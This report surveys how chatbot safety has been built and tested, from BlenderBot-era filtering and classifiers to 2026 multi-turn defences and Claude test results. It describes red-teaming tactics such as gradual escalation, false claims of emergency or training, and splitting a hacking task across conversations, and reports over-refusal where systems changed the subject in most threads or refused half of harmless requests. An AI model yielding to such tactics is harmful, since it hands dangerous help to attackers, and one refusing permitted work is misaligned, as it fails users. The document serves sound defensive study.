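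Baked-in safety starts the same way but keeps the flagged examples. The builders replace the person's reply in each one with a safe reply and train the generator to produce it. In Xu and colleagues' version, the safe reply offers to change the subject to a topic drawn at random from a list of 1,087. The table shows what each method does to an offensive example and a harmless one.

| User's message | Original reply | After filtering | After baking in |
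|---|---|---|---|
| "Holy f*ck he's ugly." | "So are you!" | Example deleted | An offer to talk about paddleboarding |
| A question about the names of two cats | The cats' names | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Filtering abuse out of the training data leaves a model with no examples of how to answer it, but the model will still produce a reply. Chatbots of this kind often copied words from the user's message and readily agreed with users, so a filtered model may repeat an insult or agree with it. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) tested the language model GPT-2 after further training on non-toxic web text. Xu and colleagues cite its finding that this training made toxic text less common overall, but that particular prompts could still cause the model to produce it. Cheruvu and colleagues later saw a similar problem with poisoned fine-tuning data, where deleting bad examples worked much worse than replacing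 them.

To compare the methods, Xu and colleagues trained small models of 400 million parameters from scratch and had them reply to Reddit threads. They also tried a filter that deleted everything by any author who had more than 12% of their posts flagged. The table gives the share of replies that a classifier flagged, before and after fine-tuning on polite conversations.

| Pretraining data | Flagged after pretraining | Flagged after fine-tuning |
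|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 15.9% | Not reported |
| Offensive authors deleted | 11.1% | 6.4% |
| Offensive examples deleted | 5.8% | 6.8% |
| Replies replaced | 0.05% | 13.2% |
| Replies replaced, in fine-tuning too | – | 0.2% |

Filtering out whole authors removed 70% of the data, compared with 30% for filtering out single examples, and the pretrained model still produced about twice as many flagged replies. Many offensive posts evidently came from people who were usually polite.

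Baked-in safety nearly eliminated flagged replies at first, but fine-tuning on ordinary polite conversation undid most of the effect, probably because those conversations contained almost no changes of subject for the model to imitate. Flagged replies became rare again when the researchers mixed many replacement examples into the fine-tuning data.

A low rate of flagged replies can also hide excessive caution, because a stock offer to change the subject always counts as safe. In *Recipes for Safety*, researchers fine-tuned the large BlenderBot with increasing weight on the replacement examples. Flagged replies in Reddit threads fell from 7.5% at the lowest weight to 0.9% at the highest, but the share of threads in which the model changed the subject rose from 0.2% to 66%. The classifier had flagged only about 30% of Reddit examples, so the model was changing the subject far more often than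 that share warranted. A version with baked-in safety from the start of pretraining changed the subject in 97% of threads. In friendly small talk, both versions changed the subject in less than 1% of replies, so testing only on small talk would have missed the problem.

### Checking replies and blocking words

A two-stage system does not change the generator. The generator writes a reply, and a classifier checks the reply and the user's message. If it flags either, the system offers to change the subject instead of sending the reply. This offer becomes part of the conversation, so the generator can respond sensibly to whatever the user writes next.

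Such a system depends on the accuracy of its classifier. When one user asked whether the bot would kill another person if nobody could see, the system with the new classifier still let through the reply that this was a tough question and that it didn't know if it could do it. But the new classifier raised few false alarms. In friendly chats, the system changed the subject in 0.3% of its replies, compared with 4.9% with the 2019 classifier.

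Word blocking takes fewer resources. During beam search, the system blocks any word or phrase on a list. This removed every listed word from BlenderBot's replies to Reddit threads, but the share of replies that a classifier flagged as offensive only fell from 10.0% to 9.1% with one list and to 7.9% with another, because the model still produced offensive replies from ordinary words. The researchers did not take this method any further.

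Another method labels every training example "safe" or "unsafe" and always requests "safe" when generating replies. This lowered BlenderBot's flagged replies only from 10.0% to 8.0%. Style labels had a larger effect on a smaller model in ordinary Reddit threads, where requesting a calm style cut flagged replies from 16.1% to 3.8%. But when people judged that model's replies to attacks, requesting a calm style was no better than requesting none.

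### How well the methods worked

People judged the main systems in three tests. In the first, each system wrote the next reply in 180 conversations from the attacks. In the second, it replied to 180 comments by Wikipedia editors, who had not been trying to provoke a chatbot. The table gives the share of acceptable replies in these two tests. In the third, judges compared a friendly conversation by each system with one by unprotected BlenderBot and chose which speaker they would rather talk to at length. A result near 50% means judges had no clear preference.

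| System | Attacks | Wikipedia comments | Preferred to plain BlenderBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 59.4% | 54.4% | 23% |
| DialoGPT | 52.8% | 68.3% | 24% |
| BlenderBot, unprotected | 55.0% | 67.8% | – |
| BlenderBot, baked-in safety | 78.3% | 100% | 49% |
| BlenderBot, two-stage, same classifier | 83.9% | 97.8% | 51% |
| BlenderBot, two-stage, new classifier | 94.4% | 97.8% | 47% |

The baked-in model and the first two-stage system used the same classifier, one to prepare the training data and the other to check messages in use. Their results on attacks differ by only ten replies, which could be chance. The live attacks give better evidence, because workers drew thousands of replies from each system. In those conversations, 29.4% of unprotected BlenderBot's replies were offensive, compared with 24.2% of the baked-in model's and 10.9% of the two-stage system's. Xu and colleagues warn that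 workers gained experience during the collection, so these rates are not exactly comparable, but the gap between the baked-in model and the two-stage system is large. It suggests that baking in helped only a little against a determined person who could adapt.

The 94.4% for the new classifier probably overstates its robustness, because the 180 test conversations came from attacks on six other systems, including the baked-in model and the two-stage system with the older classifier. Nobody had looked for the winning system's own weaknesses. Even if the figure is accurate, a third of 14-message conversations would contain at least one unsafe reply if every reply faced an attack this hard and errors were independent.

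Adding a second classifier, which flagged politics, religion, drugs, medical advice and sexual content, raised the share of acceptable replies from 94.4% to 96.6%, or four more replies out of 180. But it also made the system change the subject in 4.8% of its replies in friendly chats, 16 times as often as before.

DialoGPT's developers had filtered its training data, yet it did no better against attacks than unprotected BlenderBot. This is only weak evidence about whether filtering helps, since the two models differ in many other ways.

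Neither form of protection made BlenderBot noticeably less engaging. But the judges compared friendly conversations, in which the protected systems almost never intervened. The result is therefore little evidence of how engaging these systems are for users who want to discuss a war or a crime and are repeatedly offered another topic.

In a later study, *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) gave new users of the chatbot app Chai one of five chatbots and counted how many came back after 30 days. One chatbot had learned from replies that users had edited, including unsafe ones, and 27.6% more users came back to it than to the baseline. With a moderation layer that rejected unsafe messages, the gain was 34.5%. For a chatbot trained only on edits that had passed a safety filter, the gain was 20.6%. Moderation seemed to help keep users, while filtering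 the training data may have made the chatbot less appealing. The researchers worked for the company that runs Chai, and they give no group sizes or margins of error.

### One model or a removable layer

The two-stage system was the safest option against attacks in 2021, but Xu and colleagues still saw advantages in building safety into the generator. A single model is easier to share and needs less memory and computing power than two. Anyone who downloads a two-stage system can also remove the classifier and use the generator alone. This matters less for a chatbot offered through a company's website, because its users have no access to the classifier.

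A separate classifier is easier to improve than behaviour trained into the generator, because changing that behaviour means training the generator again. When new insults appear, developers can retrain the classifier without changing the generator or risking its ability to converse. They can also adjust the classifier's threshold if it raises too many false alarms.

Baked-in safety is harder to remove than an outer layer, but in the experiment with small models, ordinary fine-tuning on polite conversations undid most of it. Someone who wanted an offensive chatbot could fine-tune on worse material. A builder can also combine the two methods, although Xu and colleagues did not report testing this.

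### Steering the choice of words

Blocking a list of words is a crude way to control decoding, because it treats each word as always allowed or always forbidden. A second model can instead judge how suitable each word is at that point in the text. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two such models. They fine-tuned an "expert" on non-toxic online comments and an "anti-expert" on toxic ones. If P(w) is the main model's probability for the next word w, and P⁺(w) and P⁻(w) are those of the expert and anti-expert, the new probability is proportional to

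P(w) × (P⁺(w) / P⁻(w))^α

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and Liu and colleagues used 2. Suppose the main model gives "idea" twice the probability of "idiot". The expert and anti-expert give "idea" the same probability, but the anti-expert gives "idiot" four times the expert's probability. Steering then multiplies the score for "idiot" by (1/4)², or 1/16, so "idea" becomes 32 times as likely as "idiot". To keep the text fluent, the system chooses only from words that already have a fairly high probability under the main model. Unlike negative training, steering leaves the main model unchanged.

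Liu and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 with 10,000 harmless sentence openings. They generated 25 continuations of each and counted the openings for which the Perspective API rated at least one continuation toxic. The share was 52.0% without steering and 12.8% with it. Further training on the least toxic 2% of a collection of web pages, a form of filtering, reduced the share only to 36.0%. Steering raised the perplexity of the text from 25 to 32, which suggests slightly less natural wording, but human judges found the steered text as fluent as the original model's.

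The method also worked on a version of GPT-3 that the researchers could use only through OpenAI's online service. It cut the rate from 51.5% to 11.1%, even though the service provided probabilities for only the 100 most likely words.

These experiments tested how a model continues a text rather than how it replies to a person. The anti-expert was trained on single toxic comments, so it would probably do little to stop replies that are harmful only in context. The two extra models also require more computing power. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) points out that DExperts has to run both for every word.

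Newer methods often adjust a model's internal activations instead of its word probabilities. According to *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026), researchers typically compare the activations for toxic and non-toxic text. The difference gives a direction, and shifting the activations along it makes toxic output less likely. One such method, in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025), cut toxicity about eightfold in models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, with little loss of general ability.

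Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, observe that existing steering methods often change replies that would have been safe anyway, which can make them less helpful or coherent. Their method is designed to intervene only when needed. *GAPS* (2026) applies a similar approach to internal steering. At the same level of toxicity, a model with 4 billion parameters kept more of its general knowledge than it did under constant steering, but a model with 1.7 billion showed little difference. Results on such small models show that steering can work, but they don't show that companies rely on it in their main assistants.

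### The same methods in 2025 and 2026

Most pretraining still relies on simple filtering rules that remove particular websites or explicit profanity, according to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) warns that blocklists and keyword matching can throw out a great deal of useful text.

It is hard to tell how well companies filter pretraining data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that several leading developers had mentioned filtering out harmful material, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

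Newer experiments confirm that filtering alone is a poor defence. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of web text. All the models then received safety examples during instruction tuning, after which they rarely complied with harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned them on maths problems unrelated to safety and tested them again. The table gives the attack success rate in this second test. The requests covered much more than offensive language, including fraud, hacking and physical harm.

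| Pretraining data and method | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning markers and a safer search | 8.4% |

The model trained only on safe text was the easiest to misuse. The improvements came from training models on harmful material together with a good response to it. For the rewritten text, a language model turned a page about a lynching postcard into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. For the refusals, it turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant declines a harmful request, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative. The moral education texts made the same points in article form.

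The refusals are a later version of baked-in safety that replaces the random change of subject with a reply that fits the request. They also enter training much earlier than usual, which may be why later fine-tuning did less damage. The warning markers resemble the "safe" and "unsafe" labels that did little for BlenderBot. Maini and colleagues inserted a marker at random points in unsafe passages during pretraining. When the model writes a reply, the search discards the half of the possible continuations most likely, by the model's estimate, to lead to the marker. The attack success rate was 8% when the researchers introduced the marker in pretraining and about 30% when they introduced it only in fine-tuning.

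The paper is inconsistent about over-refusal. Its introduction mentions a modest effect, but its test on 300 harmless requests found none.

Some toxic text in pretraining may even be useful if the model is later steered or trained further. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters on clean web text and added varying amounts of text from 4chan. With 10% from 4chan, the average toxicity score on one test rose from 41 to 50 out of 100. But after weak internal steering, the model trained with 4chan text scored 16 and the clean model 36, and the two predicted ordinary text almost equally well. Li and colleagues explain that a model trained on more examples of toxicity represents it more distinctly, so steering can reduce it without disturbing much else. The benefit shrank when they added more than 10%.

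Filtering works better against dangerous knowledge than against toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats and found that their models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to restore that knowledge. They suspect this is because precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, and a model that has never read them cannot easily work them out, whereas insulting someone takes no special knowledge. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the results on toxicity. Some newer work, such as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), uses filtering to target dangerous capabilities.

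Developers now usually combine several methods. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose builders first removed personal data and sexual or other unsuitable content from the pretraining text. They then trained one copy of the model for general ability and another for safety, and taught a single model to imitate both. As in the baked-in BlenderBot, the safe behaviour is built into the generator, but the generator learns it from a model trained for safety instead of from a stock sentence.

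The design of two-stage systems has changed least. Classifiers such as gpt-oss-safeguard still run separately from the assistant and check the messages it receives or produces, though many now take a written policy as input. O'Brien and colleagues expect that using classifiers to check users' messages will make attacks succeed much less often but won't stop all of them.

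## Defending present-day assistants over many turns

With baked-in safety, BlenderBot learned to change the subject. Companies train present-day assistants to answer harmless requests, decline harmful ones and, where they can, steer the user towards something safer. An assistant that handles a single message well may still comply with a harmful request later in the conversation.

### How assistants learn to decline

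Assistants learn much of this from preference training, in which people or other language models choose the better of two replies. A separate reward model then learns to score replies so that the scores predict these choices. If replies A and B have scores r_A and r_B,

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A reply that scores 2 points higher than another should beat it in about 88% of comparisons. Further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If the judges prefer a polite refusal to a page of insults about a colleague, the assistant learns to refuse requests for such insults.

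The judges can also follow written rules, as people did when helping to train Sparrow, a DeepMind research assistant from 2022. A model applying the rules can compare far more replies than people could. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes training meant to align the assistant's behaviour with the values in a published document, Claude's constitution. Anthropic also has crowd workers choose between replies and attack its models.

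This training has weaknesses that matter in long conversations. *Robust Critics* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2026) points out that such methods usually reward one reply at a time, so they do not teach an assistant to avoid a reply that will cause trouble three turns later. Safety training may also have only a shallow effect. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from earlier findings that it mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. The model learns to open with a refusal, but if a reply opens cooperatively, the rest is much like what the model would have written without safety training.

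### Why a conversation is harder to defend than a message

An attacker can spread a harmful request over several messages that each look harmless. Someone who wants abusive material about an ethnic group might first ask about the group's history, then about old propaganda, and only later for new material in the same style. A classifier that checks each message separately may not flag any of them.

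The assistant also predicts its next reply from its own earlier replies. If it has already discussed the propaganda in detail, the final request is a small step from what it has just written. The user can quote its earlier answers, ask it to expand on one of them, or treat a partial answer as agreement to continue.

A longer conversation also gives the assistant more chances to fail. At the best two-stage BlenderBot's failure rate of 5.6%, the chance of at least one failure in seven independent replies would be

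1 − (1 − 0.056)⁷ = 0.33

With 20 replies it would be 68%.

Independence is a simplification. The replies in a conversation share a user, a topic and a history, so failures tend to cluster in the same conversations. Suppose that replies fail 56% of the time in the most difficult 10% of conversations and never in the rest. The average failure rate is still 5.6%, but only about 10% of seven-reply conversations will contain a failure. For a given average rate, the figure of 33% is therefore too high when failures cluster.

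A persistent attacker can raise the risk of an unsafe reply as a conversation continues. In Xu and colleagues' tests with crowdworkers, the odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 15% with each message. If the failure rate starts at 5.6% and the odds grow at that pace, the chance of at least one failure in seven replies is 64%. A failure rate measured on opening messages can therefore badly understate the risk from a determined user. But some assistants become more careful under pressure, so evaluators have to measure how the risk changes for each one.

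### Medical questions over four turns

*MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) tested how safely assistants respond over many turns, starting from 466 questions that patients might ask a chatbot. The questions invited harmful medical advice, diagnoses, prescriptions, misinformation or discrimination. After each reply, GPT-4o-mini, which could see the whole conversation and choose its own tactics, wrote a follow-up designed to obtain an unsafe answer. For comparison, Sheoran and Hao also used follow-ups written in advance, and reworded versions of these that kept the same order of tactics.

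The table gives the share of replies that were unsafe at each turn. The last row adds a classifier to warn the assistant.

| Assistant and attack | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, fixed follow-ups | 34.5% | 50.9% | 60.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, reworded follow-ups | 34.3% | 54.9% | 54.5% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, free choice of tactics | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
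| Claude Sonnet 4.5, free choice of tactics | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, free choice, with classifier | 17.2% | 46.1% | 29.0% | 26.6% |

GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were about equally safe on the first message, but by the fourth turn GPT-4.1-mini gave unsafe replies 19 times as often as Claude. A test using only single messages would have missed this difference. Claude explicitly described the user's manipulation in 0.9% of its first replies and 38.8% of its fourth replies.

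Most of GPT-4.1-mini's decline happened at the second turn, although about half of the attacker's messages at that point just restated the request. Rewording the follow-ups added almost nothing, but letting the attacker choose its tactics freely added 19 percentage points by the end. The rate for questions about discrimination, such as whether overweight patients deserve less care, rose from 34% to 89%.

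These rates include partial failures. The judge, also GPT-4o-mini, scored replies from 1 for a refusal to 5 for a full violation, and Sheoran and Hao counted any score of 3 or higher as unsafe. Only 38 of GPT-4.1-mini's 466 fourth replies, or 8%, were full violations. Some judgements were debatable. In one conversation, the assistant at first declined to say whether bleach was safe for cleaning a wound, but gave dilution ratios after the user claimed an emergency and then medical training. Very dilute bleach is a real antiseptic, so the danger depends mostly on who reads the answer and how they use it.

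Claude's improvement also depended on a weak attacker. When another copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the follow-ups, the unsafe rate at the second turn was 49.4% instead of 28.3%. Later turns in that experiment are unusable because the attacking copy increasingly refused to take part, and the software passed on its refusals as user messages. Neither assistant had a system prompt, so a hospital's chatbot built on either model might behave differently.

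The classifier in the last row sorted each message into one of the five kinds of risk or a harmless class. It blocked nothing, but placed a warning before risky messages for GPT-4.1-mini to read. By the fourth turn it chose the right class only 48.5% of the time, but it mostly confused one risk with another and rarely called a dangerous message harmless. A warning about the wrong risk still seems to have made the assistant more careful.

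However, the defence raised false alarms on 45 of 100 harmless questions. This probably overstates the rate among ordinary patients, because the questions came from XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. A false alarm only added a warning, and Sheoran and Hao did not measure how often the assistant then refused to help. Claude Sonnet raised false alarms on 16% of the same questions when used as the classifier, but they did not test it as part of the defence.

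### Reasoning about the whole conversation

A more thorough defence makes the assistant assess the conversation before it replies. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, to do this in four steps:

1. List any signs of manipulation, from a set of 11 that includes claims of authority, gradual escalation and splitting up a task.
2. Make the best case that the user's intent is harmless and the best case that it is hostile, and score how plausible each is from 1 to 10.
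3. Give the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5.
4. Answer fully if the score is 1 or 2, answer with caution if it is 3, and decline if it is 4 or 5.

The second step is meant to stop the model from settling on one reading too early. A question about poisons could come from a novelist, and an assistant that considered only the hostile reading would refuse too often.

Miah and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had annotated. They used 4,000 conversations from automated attacks and 2,400 ordinary ones. In a second stage, the model wrote eight different outputs for the same conversation, and training made the better ones more likely. Each output's advantage was

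A = 0.5 × (R_reply − mean) + 0.3 × (R_risk − mean) + 0.2 × (R_signs − mean)

where the three rewards measure whether the reply suited the situation, whether the risk score was right, and whether the model had found the right signs of manipulation. Each mean is the average of that reward over the eight outputs. Underestimating the risk by one point cost twice as much as overestimating it by one. This stage also used 600 conversations on sensitive subjects in which the user's request was harmless.

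The table compares TRACE with other defences on the same model. Attack success is the average over seven automated attack methods, each tested on 120 harmful goals. The last column gives the share of harmless but alarming-looking requests that the model answered fully.

| Defence | Attack success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, reading the conversation | 55.1% | 90.3% |
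| STAIR, an earlier reasoning defence | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| TRACE, first training stage only | 29.0% | 90.1% |
| TRACE | 14.5% | 93.3% |

STAIR blocked many attacks but refused nearly half of the harmless requests, whereas TRACE barely increased such refusals. TRACE also worked fairly well against two attack methods not used in its training, cutting their success from 81% to 20% and from 48% to 19%. The same training reduced average attack success on Qwen3-8B, another small open model, from 77.0% to 13.8%.

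The harmless requests were single messages, so they are weak evidence of how TRACE treats a harmless user over a long conversation. TRACE almost never reported signs of manipulation in ordinary long conversations, which is encouraging, but most of those were about innocuous subjects.

The assessment makes replies slower and more expensive. It averaged 251 tokens per turn in ordinary conversations and 521 under attack. An attacker who knew the list of 11 signs could also try to avoid them, or plant text meant to corrupt the assessment. Miah and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not test for it.

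### Committing to a decision first

Ma and colleagues reason that if the opening of a reply largely determines the rest, the assistant should begin by committing to a decision. Their method, ShallowDefend, has the model write a brief assessment of the user's intent, then the word "comply" or "refuse", and then the reply.

This format makes training simple because the researchers know in advance whether each training conversation is an attack, so a program can check the model's decision. The model earns a reward of 1 if its decision is correct and it has written a reply, and 0 otherwise. Only the last turn is scored, because that is where the real request comes in the training attacks. In a second version, a classifier judges the reply itself, and the model can also choose to redirect the user safely.

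The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Measure | Undefended | Reward for the decision | Reward from a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, average of five attack tests | 59.9% | 90.4% | 92.9% |
| Safe replies to human-written attacks | 38.0% | 58.5% | 71.1% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 10.0% | 20.4% | 21.6% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSB | 30.0% | 54.4% | 50.0% |
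| Conversation quality, 1–10 | 6.20 | 5.86 | 5.21 |

Most of the benefit comes from the decision line. When Ma and colleagues removed it and kept the assessment, the model did worse on human-written attacks than with no defence at all. Asking an untrained model to use the format raised the average only slightly, from 59.9% to 66.3% at best.

Refusing about half of the harmless requests in XSB would make an assistant very frustrating to use, although Ma and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as modest. The averages also make the safety gains look more certain than they are. The attacks were fixed scripts replayed against each model, so no attacker could adapt to the new defence. Even so, the defended model gave unsafe replies to 29 to 42% of the human-written attacks.

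TRACE also makes a small model judge the user's intent before replying, yet it did not increase refusals on XSTest. The training data may explain the difference. Ma and colleagues used ordinary harmless conversations, while Miah and colleagues added harmless ones on sensitive subjects, the cases a cautious model gets wrong. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the finding that adding more ordinary conversations to ShallowDefend's training reduced over-refusal only slightly.

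### Choosing among several replies

Unlike TRACE and ShallowDefend, which retrain the assistant, Belaire and colleagues leave it unchanged and train a second model, called a critic, to choose among its outputs. Their method, Dialogue Critic Guided Sampling, has two rounds per turn. The assistant first writes five guesses about what the user wants, each with a suggestion for how to respond. The critic scores the guesses, and the system picks one and asks the assistant for five replies based on it. Another critic scores the replies, and the system picks one to show the user.

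The first critic estimates how well the rest of the conversation will go. A turn earns one point if the reply is harmless and another if it helps a user with a legitimate request. If r₁, r₂, r₃ … are the points for this turn and the following ones, the critic estimates the average value of

r₁ + 0.99 r₂ + 0.99² r₃ + …

A guess that leads to a helpful answer now but a harmful one two turns later scores lower than a guess that avoids the harm. The system picks among guesses with some randomness, and a guess that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. A "robust" version also compares each guess with the worst guess, to guard against mistaking a hostile user for a harmless one.

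Belaire and colleagues tested the method with simulated users who approached their goal gradually. The table shows results for GPT-5.4-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, with a critic built on Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters. An attack counts as resisted if the assistant never gives a harmful reply or tries to help the attacker.

| System | Medical attacks resisted | Medical requests completed | General attacks resisted | General requests completed |
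|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 45.9% | 99.0% | 48.3% | 98.0% |
| With medium reasoning | 50.0% | 99.4% | 50.8% | 97.9% |
| With the robust critic | 75.5% | 96.2% | 71.3% | 98.5% |

Letting the model reason longer before replying made little difference, so the improvement seems to come from the critic. About a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. When Zephyr also wrote the replies, the robust version resisted 62.5% to 69.0% of attacks on four test sets.

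The critic took only about six hours to train on two powerful graphics processors. Using it is more demanding, because the assistant has to write five guesses and five replies for each reply the user sees. Belaire and colleagues prove that picking guesses this way cannot lower their average critic score. But that guarantee is useful only if the critic scores accurately, and the critic can't help if all five options are bad. They also scored the tests with the same kind of automatic judgements they used to train the critic, which may make the results look better than they are.

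### Detecting attacks from inside the model

Other defences try to stop an attack before the assistant writes anything. One detector, GradSafe, adds a cooperative opening such as "Sure" to the user's message. It then calculates the gradient, which describes how training would change the model's parameters to make that opening more likely. Harmful requests tend to produce similar gradients, so the detector compares each new gradient with an average one from known harmful requests:

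score = cos(gradient for this message, average gradient for harmful requests)

GradSafe's score is higher when the two directions are closer. Its developers designed it for single messages. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) applied it to groups of consecutive user messages and took the highest score in each conversation. They used Llama-3.1-8B and 537 human-written multi-turn attacks.

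The detector reached a ROC-AUC of 0.98 for groups of three messages when a language model wrote the harmless conversations. This fell to 0.76 when the harmless conversations were 2,000 real ones from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs. A threshold that wrongly flagged 9% of the artificial conversations flagged 91% of the real ones. The artificial conversations were short, polished and about subjects like cooking, while real users write about upsetting or political matters and sometimes paste in odd instructions. A few WildChat conversations contained attack templates, so some of those flags were arguably right, but there were far too few to explain the difference.

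The detector did best when it scored each message alone, with a ROC-AUC of 0.81. Including more of the conversation made it worse, probably because harmless text around a harmful message dilutes the signal. Scoring messages alone, it still caught only about half of the attacks at a threshold that flagged 10% of the real conversations.

The detector failed on Crescendo, an automated attack that escalates gradually. On 149 successful Crescendo conversations, its ROC-AUC was 0.50 for single messages, no better than guessing, and 0.31 for groups of three messages, so attacks usually looked safer than ordinary conversations. The attacker's messages were calm and formal, and the harmful content appeared mainly in the assistant's replies, which the detector didn't read. On Qwen2.5-7B, the detector was also close to guessing on the human-written attacks, at 0.55 to 0.59, and reading the whole conversation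 worked best instead of worst. A company would therefore have to test such a detector again for every model, using its own users' conversations.

### Long conversations with Claude in 2026

Most of these defences have been tested only on small models, and companies' own tests give a better idea of how their leading assistants behave. In Anthropic's multi-turn tests, its policy experts describe a user's character, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. A conversation passes only if the assistant responds appropriately throughout. The table shows results for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, with and without the system prompt that Anthropic uses on its website, claude.ai.

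| Subject | Single harmful or risky messages, no system prompt | Conversations, no system prompt | Conversations, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.3% | 60% | 94% |
| Child safety | 99.9% | 84% | 100% |
| Elections | 99.7% | 90% | 88% |

The drop from single messages to conversations is large, especially for suicide and self-harm. Some of it comes from stricter grading, since one poor reply fails a whole conversation. In the self-harm conversations, for example, Claude sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, while discouraging it and directing the user to human support. The 60% also has a wide margin of error, 14 points either way.

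The system prompt helped a great deal with self-harm and child safety but made no clear difference on elections. Companies that build their own products on the model do not get this prompt automatically, and Anthropic advises them to add similar safeguards. The figures cover the assistant without the additional classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses in its products.

Anthropic's reviewers found that Claude sometimes helped before it knew what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. In tests on violent extremism, it was slightly more willing than its predecessor to speak as an extremist when the user called it an academic or historical exercise. It still refused the most clearly harmful requests, and without a system prompt it refused none of the harmless single messages in the main test. Claude therefore over-refuses much less than the small models trained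 with ShallowDefend, although the test questions were different.

Newer models have not improved steadily on this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes the model's behaviour over several turns as similar to the previous Opus model's, with replies that were sometimes longer and more detailed than they should have been. For Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse in some ways, and that it had largely fixed this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. Changing a system prompt is quick, but it protects only the products that use the new prompt.

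An attacker can also spread a request over separate conversations. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, divided some hacking tasks into requests that were each defensive or educational. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the overall aim, but Fable 5.1 answered many of the smaller requests. In four sessions, the testers obtained a working attack by combining its answers with the work of a less capable model, which supplied the most dangerous steps. They never obtained one from Fable 5.1 alone. A defence that reads the whole conversation, as TRACE does, cannot recognise a plan when most of it is outside that conversation.

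## What a system should say to an offensive message

Abuse is common enough that every public chatbot needs a way of answering it. Estimates of how much of what users write is abusive range from 5 to 30%, but the studies did not all count the same thing. Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019), in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, searched 600,000 conversations for abusive keywords and found abuse in about 5% of the material. They cite earlier reports of 11% and 30%. In *ConvAbuse* (2021), a dataset of abuse directed at conversational systems, more than half of the examples contain sexism or sexual harassment.

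A system can answer in several ways:

| Kind of reply | Sample line |
|---|---|
| Changing the subject | "I'd rather not talk about that. So, who's your favorite musician?" |
| Polite refusal | "That is not something I feel compelled to answer." |
| Joke | "Dirt, grime" (to a user who asked the bot to talk dirty) |
| Empathy | "If I could talk about it I would, but I really can't." |
| Rebuke | "That is a very suggestive thing to say." |
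| Reasoned disagreement | "It's not right to think gays are animals." |

Cercas Curry and Rieser collected the refusal and the joke from existing chatbots. The disagreement comes from *PROSOCIALDIALOG*, by Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022). Li, Soylu and Manning (2021) used the other three in a live experiment, reported in *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users*.

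### Which replies people find appropriate

Cercas Curry and Rieser condensed the abuse they had found into 109 typical messages. They sent these to 12 chatbots and voice assistants, plus five adult chatbots for comparison, and collected 2,441 replies. Crowdworkers then rated how acceptable the replies would be in a workplace. The table gives average scores from 0 to 1 for some of the reply types.

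| Reply | Questions about gender or sexuality | Sexualised comments | Sexualised insults | Sexual demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.478 | 0.493 | 0.491 | 0.465 |
| Avoiding a direct answer | 0.376 | 0.414 | 0.417 | 0.483 |
| Joke | 0.440 | 0.396 | – | 0.432 |
| Telling the user off | 0.404 | 0.407 | 0.453 | 0.434 |
| Turning the question back | 0.410 | 0.415 | 0.380 | 0.432 |
| Flirting | 0.360 | 0.340 | 0.322 | 0.345 |
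| Insulting the user back | 0.345 | 0.393 | 0.327 | 0.333 |

Polite refusal came first for three kinds of abuse and second for sexual demands. Most other differences were small, and the overall scores of the middle-ranking replies did not differ significantly. Telling the user off did best after an insult, which suggests that raters wanted a firmer reply to a more direct attack.

Men and women gave similar ratings, but ratings varied with age. Raters aged 45 and over scored jokes at 0.308, lower than any other type of reply, while those aged 25 to 34 scored them at 0.445, second only to polite refusal. Joking is therefore risky when the system does not know the user's age.

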